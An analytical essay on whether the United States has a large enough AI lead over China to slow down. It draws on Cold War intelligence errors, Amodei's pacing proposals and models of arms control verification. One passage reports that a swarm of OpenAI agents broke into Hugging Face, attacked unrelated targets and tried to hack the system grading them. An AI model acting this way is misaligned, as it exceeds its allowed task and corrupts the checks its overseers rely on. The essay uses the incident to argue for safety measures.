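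Some of the evidence suggested that the Soviet missile force was smaller than feared. A panel of outside missile experts had expected 30 to 40 tests by July 1959, but the Soviets had carried out only 25 by late August. The panel concluded that Moscow was not running a crash programme, though it still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. By April 1960, analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the known test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile branch, calculated that a force of 500 missiles might take up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide.

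The agencies attributed the lack of evidence to gaps in their coverage. U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country, and the flights ended after the Soviets shot one down on 1 May 1960. According to Stoertz, the analysts decided that they could not conclude from the lack of firm evidence that there were no missiles. Missiles might indeed have existed where nobody had looked, but each suspected site that turned out to be empty should have lowered the analysts' estimate. Similarly, seeing no sign of a hidden AGI programme should lower the estimated chance that one exists.

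The SS-6 made a good space rocket but a poor weapon. It was huge, needed elaborate support facilities and could not hold its fuel for long. The agencies later judged that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile.

New sources exposed the mistake. In August 1960 a Corona satellite returned the first usable photographs, and by the following summer better ones had shown two ICBM complexes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported in May 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. Evidence from the test range, including an explosion that killed the head of the Soviet missile forces, showed that Moscow was working on new missiles. By September, American intelligence had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The Center for the Study of National Reconnaissance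 (2012) credits Corona with giving the United States an exact count of Soviet ballistic missiles.

The new evidence lowered some estimates but supported the earlier figure of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans, had made better forecasts of ICBMs but did rather badly on shorter-range missiles. The two countries had made different assumptions, and neither set produced good forecasts for both kinds of missile.

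Both the accurate and the inaccurate forecasters also had an interest in the figures they gave. The Air Force, which operated America's bombers and ICBMs, consistently gave high figures, while the Army and Navy gave low ones and came closest. Parkinson and Potter observe that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Army and Navy may therefore have been right for reasons no better than the Air Force's.

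Dwight Eisenhower and John F. Kennedy both made policy under the mistaken estimates, as the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* recounts. Eisenhower's government arranged to station shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and continued the American build-up after the September 1961 estimate. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. Correcting the mistake also had risks. In October 1961 a senior American official announced that the United States was well ahead, and many historians think that exposing Soviet weakness in this way helped lead Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the next year.

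### Team B and Soviet intentions

By 1976 analysts could count Soviet missile silos from satellite images, and the dispute had moved on to what the missiles were for. The president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed that the intelligence agencies were underestimating the threat. George Bush, then head of the CIA, let three panels of outsiders review the same data. Two panels studied technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims and is the one usually called "Team B".

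Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), warned that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983. Team B based these judgements on Soviet military doctrine, the scale of the arms build-up, civil defence, and Soviet conduct in Africa and the Middle East. It accused US intelligence agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place, for example by seeing nuclear war as suicide.

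This was a fair warning, and the agencies had underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build in the later 1960s. But Team B replaced one assumption with another. It found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, yet suggested that Moscow might already have deployed one. Its members had only 12 weeks, and the organisers had deliberately chosen people with "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) concluded that this choice of members had predetermined the outcome. The committee thought the technical panels had done better, but did not judge whose estimates of the Soviet Union were correct.

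Evidence of what Soviet leaders had believed came out much later, when an American defence contractor interviewed former Soviet officials as the Soviet Union was collapsing. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, a 1968 Defence Ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In 1981 the General Staff concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic.

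Data on the weapons support the former officials' accounts, although the officials have reason to present themselves as sensible. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used Soviet records to show that American analysts had overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of their silos. Podvig concluded that Moscow had neither a plan for winning a nuclear war nor the means to win one. One of the technical panels had examined missile accuracy, and after 1976 the agencies generally assumed that Soviet warheads would land within about 400 metres of their targets rather than 470. If Podvig is right, the panel moved the estimate in the wrong direction, even though the Senate committee praised how the technical panels had worked.

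Team B was right that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war, but it wrongly inferred that Soviet leaders expected to win. They supported the preparations while recognising that nobody would survive such a war, according to the History News Network. The historian Raymond Garthoff judged that "virtually all" of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, still defends Team B's approach. NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that mirror-imaging continues to distort American assessments of adversaries. That warning is still useful, but Team B's record shows that analysts can avoid mirror-imaging and still misjudge a rival.

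Podvig attributes the US arms build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s largely to the sense of vulnerability that the new Soviet missiles caused. Team B contributed to that sense, though it is hard to say how much, because the Soviet build-up was real and would have alarmed many Americans anyway.

### Soviet biological weapons

Western governments made the opposite error about Soviet biological weapons. The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both it and the Soviet Union signed an international convention banning them. Western governments had suspicions about Soviet compliance, but they did not know how large the Soviet programme was or would become.

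They had little evidence. The convention provided for no routine inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. The best clue was an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, which killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected a leak from a nearby military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, among others, found their explanation plausible.

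Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. They placed much of it in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989, 17 years after the signing, and revealed the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. In 1994, Meselson's own team showed that the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military site.

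The United States did not restart its offensive programme in those 17 years, and Western forces prepared for a much smaller threat than the one they faced. There is no sign that the Soviet Union used its secret advantage to coerce the United States, which could still have answered an attack with nuclear weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. So while the United States was underestimating the Soviet programme, some of the people running it were overestimating what the Americans were doing.

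### The Soviet war scare

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that the United States and its NATO allies might launch a surprise nuclear attack. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced a worldwide intelligence operation called RYAN to look for signs of such an attack.

Some of the evidence was serious. American Pershing II missiles, due in West Germany in late 1983, could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, and American ships and aircraft were exercising close to Soviet borders. But Moscow also told its officers abroad to report nearly worthless evidence, such as lit windows in government ministries at night and blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, said that his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

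In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, which rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. NATO was not planning a surprise attack, but Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

Western governments learned of the Soviet fear largely from Gordievsky, and American analysts were slow to believe it. In May 1984 US intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The president's intelligence advisory board disagreed in 1990, warning that the United States might have put relations on "a hair trigger", but its report stayed secret until 2015. Historians still argue about how afraid Moscow was. In 2020 Simon Miles used Eastern bloc archives to argue that Able Archer did not cause a panic.

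Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in Europe, advised against raising the alert level in response to the Soviet moves. Matching the Soviet alert would have looked to Moscow like confirmation of its fears. Reagan made a more conciliatory speech in January 1984, though it is unclear how much the war scare influenced it.

The war scare overlapped with the years when Team B had expected the Soviet threat to peak. Each side was preparing for a nuclear war it did not want, and some on each side took the other's preparations as evidence of a plan to start one.

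### Is fear of Chinese AI a new missile gap?

In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (October 2026), Ben Vagle, a law student at Stanford, applies the best known of these cases, the missile gap, to AI. He argues that people who expect China to win the race if the United States paces its AI development are misreading China's capabilities. An earlier article, *Do We Have an AI Gap*, compared the politics of the two gaps and called talk of an AI gap a rallying cry that conveniently justifies bigger AI budgets.

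*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares the reaction to Sputnik with the reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025, when Schumer told the Senate that people were calling its new model AI's "Sputnik moment". In both cases, people judged a whole national programme by one impressive achievement. Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, but not that it had hundreds of missiles. Similarly, DeepSeek's model proved that a Chinese company could come close to the American frontier, though China might still have lacked the compute to stay there.

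In 1960, American specialists expected the Soviet Union to pull ahead in missiles, whereas China is several months behind in AI by current measurements. The missile gap is therefore a closer parallel to American public opinion today, since far more Americans think China leads in AI than think the United States does.

The evidence is also better now, because anyone can download and test China's leading open models, whereas no American could examine a deployed Soviet ICBM in 1960. China can do at least what those models can, and Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China also runs models that are not public. A mistake like the missile gap, when the feared weapons hardly existed, is therefore unlikely for today's Chinese models but quite possible for a secret AGI programme or a hidden stock of chips.

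The later history of the missile gap also limits what Vagle can conclude from it. The forecasts for 1961 were badly wrong, but the Soviet Union later built a large force and had more ICBMs than the United States by about 1970. Penkovsky had warned of this in the same report in which he called the gap a hoax. If Washington had stopped building missiles when it learned the truth, the Soviet Union would have overtaken it sooner. By analogy, evidence that China is behind in AI makes a short American slowdown look safer, but is less informative about a long one.

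Opponents of a slowdown can cite the Soviet biological weapons programme. Moscow signed a ban and secretly expanded its programme, while the United States complied. China might do the same with an agreement on AI. In the closest current version of this argument, NIPP (2026) accuses China of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid its obligations and block enforcement. If this is accurate, it is a reason to distrust unenforceable promises, but it is weaker evidence that China would run a secret weapons programme, because breaking trade rules is more visible and much less dangerous.

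Biological weapons programmes resemble AI in that the same laboratories and skills serve both civilian and military purposes. Biopreparat could hide its work in ordinary-looking buildings, but the largest AI projects are harder to hide because they need data centres with enormous supplies of electricity. A model that needs only tens of thousands of chips would be easier to conceal.

There is also a risk of underestimating what China can already do. In the podcast episode *The Dangerous Comfort of Underselling China's Military* (Shugart and Wiley, 2026), Tom Shugart criticises Americans who assume that they could easily defeat China in a war over Taiwan, and points to China's purchases of highly specific military equipment. His argument is about conventional forces and doesn't contradict Vagle's, since China could be strong near Taiwan and behind in AI.

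Vagle's analogy is about how far China has got, while the biological one is about whether China would keep a promise. China could be well behind and also cheat. Cheating would then matter less at first, because China would have further to go, but the danger would grow the longer the cheating went unnoticed.

### What the cases can and cannot show

In most of these cases, new evidence from captured papers, photographs, spies or defectors corrected the mistake. Re-examining old evidence helped much less. In April 1960 the CIA put about 30 analysts on the Soviet missile problem full time, but the next joint estimate, that August, had 36 dissenting footnotes. When Penkovsky's first report arrived, Inlow recognised that the evidence collected over three years "really hadn't been much". Team B also re-examined existing data and ended up further from the truth about Soviet aims. The expert panel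 that noticed the slow pace of missile tests in 1959 is a partial exception, since it correctly rejected the idea of a crash programme but still expected far too many missiles.

The cases cannot show whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. Four of the five are overestimates, but people chose them afterwards because they were dramatic. A programme that nobody ever discovered could not be on the list, and correct forecasts, such as the one about shorter-range Soviet missiles, rarely become famous. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Smith describes trying to avoid this problem by counting the right and wrong judgements in past American estimates, which he found impossible. Without such a count, nobody can apply a Cold War error rate to China.

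AI is also harder to count than missiles. A 1961 launch site was large and stayed in one place, so analysts could tell from a satellite photograph whether it existed. A photograph of a data centre doesn't show the models inside or what people use them for. Even an exact count would not establish a rival's intentions, as the Team B dispute showed.

The corrections may also have come too slowly to be a guide for AI. The agencies took almost four years, from December 1957 to September 1961, to correct their estimate of a missile gap. It took 17 years to learn the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. When a lead in AI is only a few months, a government that took years to discover its mistake would already have made most of the decisions based on it.

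People can also pick whichever precedent supports the policy they want. The White House's AI Action Plan invokes the space race, in which the United States started behind, spent heavily and won. Lawfare points out that the space race had a clear end, the Moon landing, and that AI has no equivalent. Advocates of restraint can cite the missile gap, and advocates of vigilance can cite Biopreparat. All of them would still need current evidence that China resembles the Soviet Union in the relevant way.

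## How an uncertain lead affects the case for slowing down

A country that is ahead in AI can use its lead to work on safety. If it is eight months ahead, it can stop for eight months before a rival that keeps going at the same speed catches up. Aschenbrenner wanted to use part of a two-year lead this way. Dario Amodei made a similar proposal in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, saying that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that making its own systems safe.

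Amodei saw two ways to get such a lead. The United States could speed up, which would leave it less time to be careful, or it could hold China back. He favoured export controls because they widen the gap without using up that time. The usual objection to American safety laws is that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, and Amodei called this objection "absolutely correct".

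About a year and a half later he called for a slowdown himself, when the United States had a much smaller lead to draw on. In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent had put that lead at just three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. That November, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave recursive self-improvement as one of two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.

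His other reason is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

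He does not propose to stop training models. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
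2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can learn what goes wrong by studying today's models. He believes that if they spent an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

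In his essay, Amodei argues that American companies should slow down only by an amount "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian states, in a passage that Shultz (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If they slowed down more than that, he argues, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. Those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding, and even if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

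To protect the US lead, Amodei asks Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wants action against unauthorised distillation and better security at American labs.

According to Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Musk and Altman in endorsing the essay the same day. Critics attacked it from both sides. Leavy (2026) called it a gift to China in an UnHerd headline, while Shultz objected that Amodei had no evidence for implying that Chinese developers don't care about alignment.

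In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that Amodei's essay never explains what a lead consists of. This makes Amodei's limit hard to apply, since by Epoch AI's estimates it would be about four months if Washington measured general performance and six to seven months if it measured cyber capabilities. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. That is unfair, since the essay's passage on China covers both possibilities.

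In the essay, Amodei also asks for an extra year or two, which is longer than the estimated lead of three to nine months. In 2025 he suggested using a quarter of the lead, which would be one month if the lead is four months. The plan therefore works only if the United States widens its lead or China slows down too. Anthropic hopes that tighter controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, but that would take time, and Amodei wants to slow down now.

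### How much time a lead can buy

As an illustration, suppose American officials think the lead is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 15 months. A six-month halt would then have a 25% chance of losing the lead, because 3 of the 12 months in the range fall below six months. A nine-month halt would have a 50% chance of losing it, even though the average lead is nine months. If the range were 3 to 9 months, which is closer to the estimates from 2026, even a six-month halt would have a 50% chance of losing the lead.

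So Amodei's limit can't be stated in months until someone decides how much risk of losing the lead to accept. With the wider range, an official who would accept a 10% chance of losing it could allow a halt of about four months.

Officials can also reassess the lead during a halt. Suppose they could measure it accurately three months into a six-month halt, and ended the halt at once if less than three months of lead remained. They would almost never fall behind, and the halt would still last 5.25 months on average. In practice they would do worse, because they can't test China's unreleased models and a lab needs time to return to full speed.

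Most proposals would slow development rather than stop it. A country 8 months ahead that halves its pace loses half a month of its lead every month, so a follower that does all its own research catches up in 16 months. If half the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, halving the leader's pace also slows the follower by a quarter. The lead then shrinks by only a quarter of a month every month, and the follower takes 32 months to catch up.

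More generally, let L be the lead in months, s the leader's pace as a fraction of full speed, and c the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying the leader. Then

months until the follower catches up = L / ((1 − c)(1 − s))

Each month the leader also falls (1 − s) months behind where it would have been at full speed. The total delay it can afford is therefore L / (1 − c), whatever pace it chooses. Against an independent follower, an eight-month lead buys eight months of delay, and the leader can take them by stopping for 8 months or by running at half speed for 16. The table shows the affordable delay in months:

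| Lead | No copying | A quarter copied | Half copied | Three quarters copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 months | 8 | 11 | 16 | 32 |
| 15 months | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

The copied share probably matters more at present than the other unknown in the table, the size of the lead. The 2026 estimates of the lead differ by a factor of three, and researchers can narrow that range by testing more models. Nobody has measured the copied share, and the US government and people familiar with the Chinese labs disagree about how much distillation matters. Raising the share from zero to three quarters makes the delay that the lead allows four times as long. For a four-month lead to allow Amodei's extra year, two thirds of Chinese progress would have to come from copying.

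The formula probably overstates the lead that remains after a slowdown, because it assumes that copying slows as soon as the leader does. A follower several months behind could keep learning from models that already exist. If copying instead depends on how far behind the follower is, 16 months at half speed cuts an eight-month lead to about three months, rather than the four the formula gives.

Blocking the copying would help the leader more. If half the follower's progress came from copying and the United States stopped all of it, the follower would slow to half its former speed. The leader could then slow to half speed too and keep its whole lead, at least until the follower did more research of its own. This is a good reason for Amodei to combine a slowdown with action against distillation.

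### Whether near-parity leaves a good option

Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that if the United States and China were evenly matched, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them. He called this a dilemma with "no options". AI would be so valuable, economically and militarily, that both sides would rationally keep developing it.

Goldstein and Salib drew the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Lawfare, March 2025). They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts ten miles away, should run. If both runners start at the starting line, they should agree to cancel the race, because each has a large chance of dying.

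Suppose, for illustration, that winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing is worth 0 and cancelling is worth 60. A country with a 90% chance of winning expects 90 from racing, so it won't cancel. If each country has a 50% chance, both expect 50 from racing and would rather cancel.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that racing harder gains little when the two sides are level. They reason that if AI speeds up its own development, each step ahead is worth more than the one before, so the first step is worth least. This argument is weaker, because an early step can compound into a large lead, and a country should count that future gain too.

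The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone can cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib accept that if winning and losing were the only options, a runner should "run like mad". But they propose a third option, a joint US-China frontier lab that would give both countries the best systems at the same time. Amodei was sceptical. He said that one law can bind all the American companies, but no authority stands above the United States and China. He thought agreements might make things about 10% safer.

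Suppose that in the example China might break the agreement undetected and win. Cancelling is then worth more to the United States than racing only if the chance of this is below about 17%. Cheating is also more dangerous when the countries are nearly level, because a small secret advance is enough to win, whereas a country with a long lead could survive the same deception. Being level therefore gives both countries more reason to want an agreement, but it also means they need better ways to check it.

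Amodei's position has since moved closer to Goldstein and Salib's. In 2025 he told people who wanted a pause that they first had to find compelling evidence that AI threatened every country. After the Hugging Face incident he made global coordination part of his plan, and by December 2026 he supported a pause on condition that it was global, included China and could be verified, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

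Amodei recommends widening the lead, but Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival might attack before it falls too far behind. Bauschard cites a report that China could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

### Compute as the real advantage

Parrack assumes that slowing down would be good for safety and asks whether the United States has a large enough lead to do it. He calls this slowdown pacing, which means running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute labs use for it, while continuing to deploy AI. He concludes that the lead seems large enough, because the real American advantage is a multiyear lead in compute (about nine times China's total) rather than a few months' lead in research.

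He first argues that pacing may lose little time, because haste also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If a steadier pace avoided setbacks like these, the time saved could make up for a short slowdown, but it is unlikely to make up for one of a year or two.

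Parrack also thinks that pacing would give labs time to protect themselves against spies, and that the lead is unreliable without that protection. But the spies would have the extra time too, so this argument works only if the labs improve their security faster than the spies improve their methods.

His main argument is that compute speeds up research, so the United States could give up some of its lead to work on safety and regain it later. If a leading American lab works 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, as he estimates, it would take about a year to regain a six-month lead.

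The argument that compute can rebuild a lost lead and the argument that copying makes a slowdown less harmful partly cancel out. If Chinese labs copy a lot, a slowdown sets the United States back less, but extra compute won't build much of a lead because China copies the results. If they copy little, compute can rebuild the lead, but each month of delay takes a full month off it. Supporters of a slowdown can count on some benefit either way, but they can't add the two together.

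One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute for one lab to match American capabilities. It judged that China had enough chips to match training runs that use about 100,000 chips, and possibly 300,000 to 500,000, but that a single frontier model might need millions by 2030. Kaplan's disclosures strengthen the objection because they suggest that a frontier model needs less compute than outsiders had assumed.

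Parrack's figures also suggest that the United States could respond by combining the compute of two labs. Suppose the leading Chinese lab has a fifth of China's compute. A pooled Chinese project would then have 1.4 times as much compute as the leading American lab, and would do research about 1.2 times as fast. But two American labs the size of the leading one would together have 1.4 times as much compute as all of China. They would need the legal permission to coordinate that Amodei's second step requires. Pooling in China would also take chips away from businesses that were using them.

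Another objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because of smuggling and other factors. If failing controls let every Chinese lab double its compute, a leading American lab's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75, and its research speed from 1.9 times China's to about 1.3. It would need 57% of its compute to match its Chinese rival, instead of 29%. Pacing would still be possible, but it would leave much less compute for safety work and customers.

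The third objection is that the United States might misjudge its lead and fall behind by accident. An American lab that was three months behind but worked 1.9 times as fast would catch up in a little over three months. The United States could also run far more copies of a slightly worse model in the meantime. That is reassuring if AI changes the balance of power gradually. But if recursive self-improvement began in China first, the Chinese lab might speed up before the extra American compute had any effect. Parrack's case is therefore weakest if AI progress accelerates suddenly, and that possibility is one of the main reasons people want to slow down.

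### A pause by the United States alone

A unilateral pause sacrifices more than any other way of slowing down, because the United States gives up its lead and China promises nothing in return. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely.

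Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing.

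The case for this plan depends on keeping the first pause short. In the example with a lead of 3 to 15 months, a three-month pause never loses the lead. A pause would also give Beijing some evidence that Washington isn't set on dominance, since a government that was would be reluctant to risk its advantage. But Beijing might give that evidence less weight if Washington tightened chip controls at the same time. Beijing could also gain by dragging out the talks.

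Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is needed to make AI safe. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any estimate of the American lead. If he is right, measuring the lead more exactly would hardly change the decision, because neither three months nor nine would be enough. If an extra year or two is enough, as Amodei believes, the size of the lead and the amount of copying could determine whether the United States can slow down for long enough on its own.

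### A slowdown among democracies

If all the companies in democratic countries slow down together, they don't have to fear being overtaken by one another, but their joint lead over China still limits how long the slowdown can last. Amodei's second essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has delayed a pretraining run by six weeks.

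The AI Futures Project has estimated how much delay such measures would cause. Its figures come from a model of AI progress with wide uncertainty. The last row is from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), and the others are from Lifland.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
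| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months to the first, 3.5 to 5 months to the second |
| Capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

Anthropic's steps are tiny compared with even a three-month lead. If China copied nothing, the proposed waiting period would use up half of a four-month lead before AI research was fully automated, and nearly all of the lead or more by the later milestone. The 15% cap would use up more than the whole four-month lead unless copying made up two thirds of Chinese progress. With an eight-month lead, that share would be one third. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent a loss of control, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

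Amodei answers the objection about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, according to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The arithmetic supports this for a waiting period of a few months, but for a cap that delays the United States by a year, his argument depends on those restraints working.

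### A slowdown that includes China

If China slowed down by the same proportion as the United States, the American lead would no longer limit how long the slowdown could last. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and both countries halve their pace. China then needs 16 months to reach the current American position, so the lead in calendar time doubles. The United States would welcome that, but China would be agreeing to stay behind for longer.

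The size of the lead would still matter as protection against cheating. If China secretly went back to full speed while the United States stayed at half speed, an eight-month lead would last 16 months and a three-month lead would last six. If both had agreed to stop completely, the same leads would last only eight months and three, so inspectors would have half as long to discover a violation.

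## Whether a joint slowdown could be agreed and verified

To verify a slowdown that included China, each government would have to see enough of the other's AI work to catch a violation in time. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that attempts to limit weapons usually fail because states can't safely show each other enough to verify compliance.

### What inspections give away

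Arms races are expensive for both sides, so rivals could usually both gain by agreeing to stop. They rarely do, partly because each fears the other will cheat. A state could remove its rival's fear by opening its bases and factories to inspectors, but an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement must let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no agreement is possible. States can sometimes avoid this problem because satellites and spies reveal enough without inspections.

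One of their results is that two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing of military use, even if cheating would quickly produce a decisive weapon. Perfect inspections would expose the cheating at once, so the honest state would be no worse off than without a deal. The prospect of a decisive weapon therefore doesn't by itself rule out a treaty on AI, although Aschenbrenner thought it did. But the result requires nearly perfect inspections, which may be impossible for AI.

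Iraq in the 1990s shows what can happen when inspections threaten a government's security. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Most American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

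An official could make the same mistake about China. In the earlier example, China's refusal to admit inspectors raised the official's estimate of the probability that China was hostile from 50% to 69%. That calculation assumed that a China that was merely fearful would refuse 40% of the time. If a fearful China would refuse 80% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 53%.

AI inspections would reveal a lot to a rival. An inspector who can examine a training run may learn how to repeat it, and one who can copy the weights has the model. A list of sites and power lines would help a government planning sabotage, which Katzke and Futerman expect a losing rival to consider. American labs have more secrets worth stealing because they are ahead, but China may have weaknesses to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war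 material were. China would have a similar reason to refuse if it had fewer chips than Washington feared, and if it had many smuggled chips, it would not want to expose its suppliers.

Coe and Vaynman's cases cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, and in several of them officials discussed this trade-off in private. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that the politics are hard mainly because each side refuses the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks.

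### How quickly inspectors must catch a violation

Suppose a state would gain g if it cheated successfully and lose l if inspectors caught it in time. On average, cheating would leave the state worse off if the chance of being caught in time is more than g/(g + l). If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors need a more than 90% chance of catching it. If AI promised a decisive advantage, the gain might be 99 times the loss, and inspectors would need a more than 99% chance.

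If inspectors have a chance p of finding a violation each month, and cheating takes n months to pay off, then

chance of catching it in time = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is a simpler version of the condition in Coe and Vaynman's model. The table shows how good the monthly check has to be:

| Time before cheating pays off | Monthly chance needed to catch 90% of violations | Monthly chance needed to catch 99% |
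|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90% | 99% |
| 3 months | 54% | 78% |
| 6 months | 32% | 54% |
| 12 months | 17% | 32% |

A check with about a one-in-six chance of detecting a violation each month is good enough for the 90% standard if cheating takes a year to produce an advantage. If cheating produces an advantage within a month, the same check misses about five out of six violations in that time.

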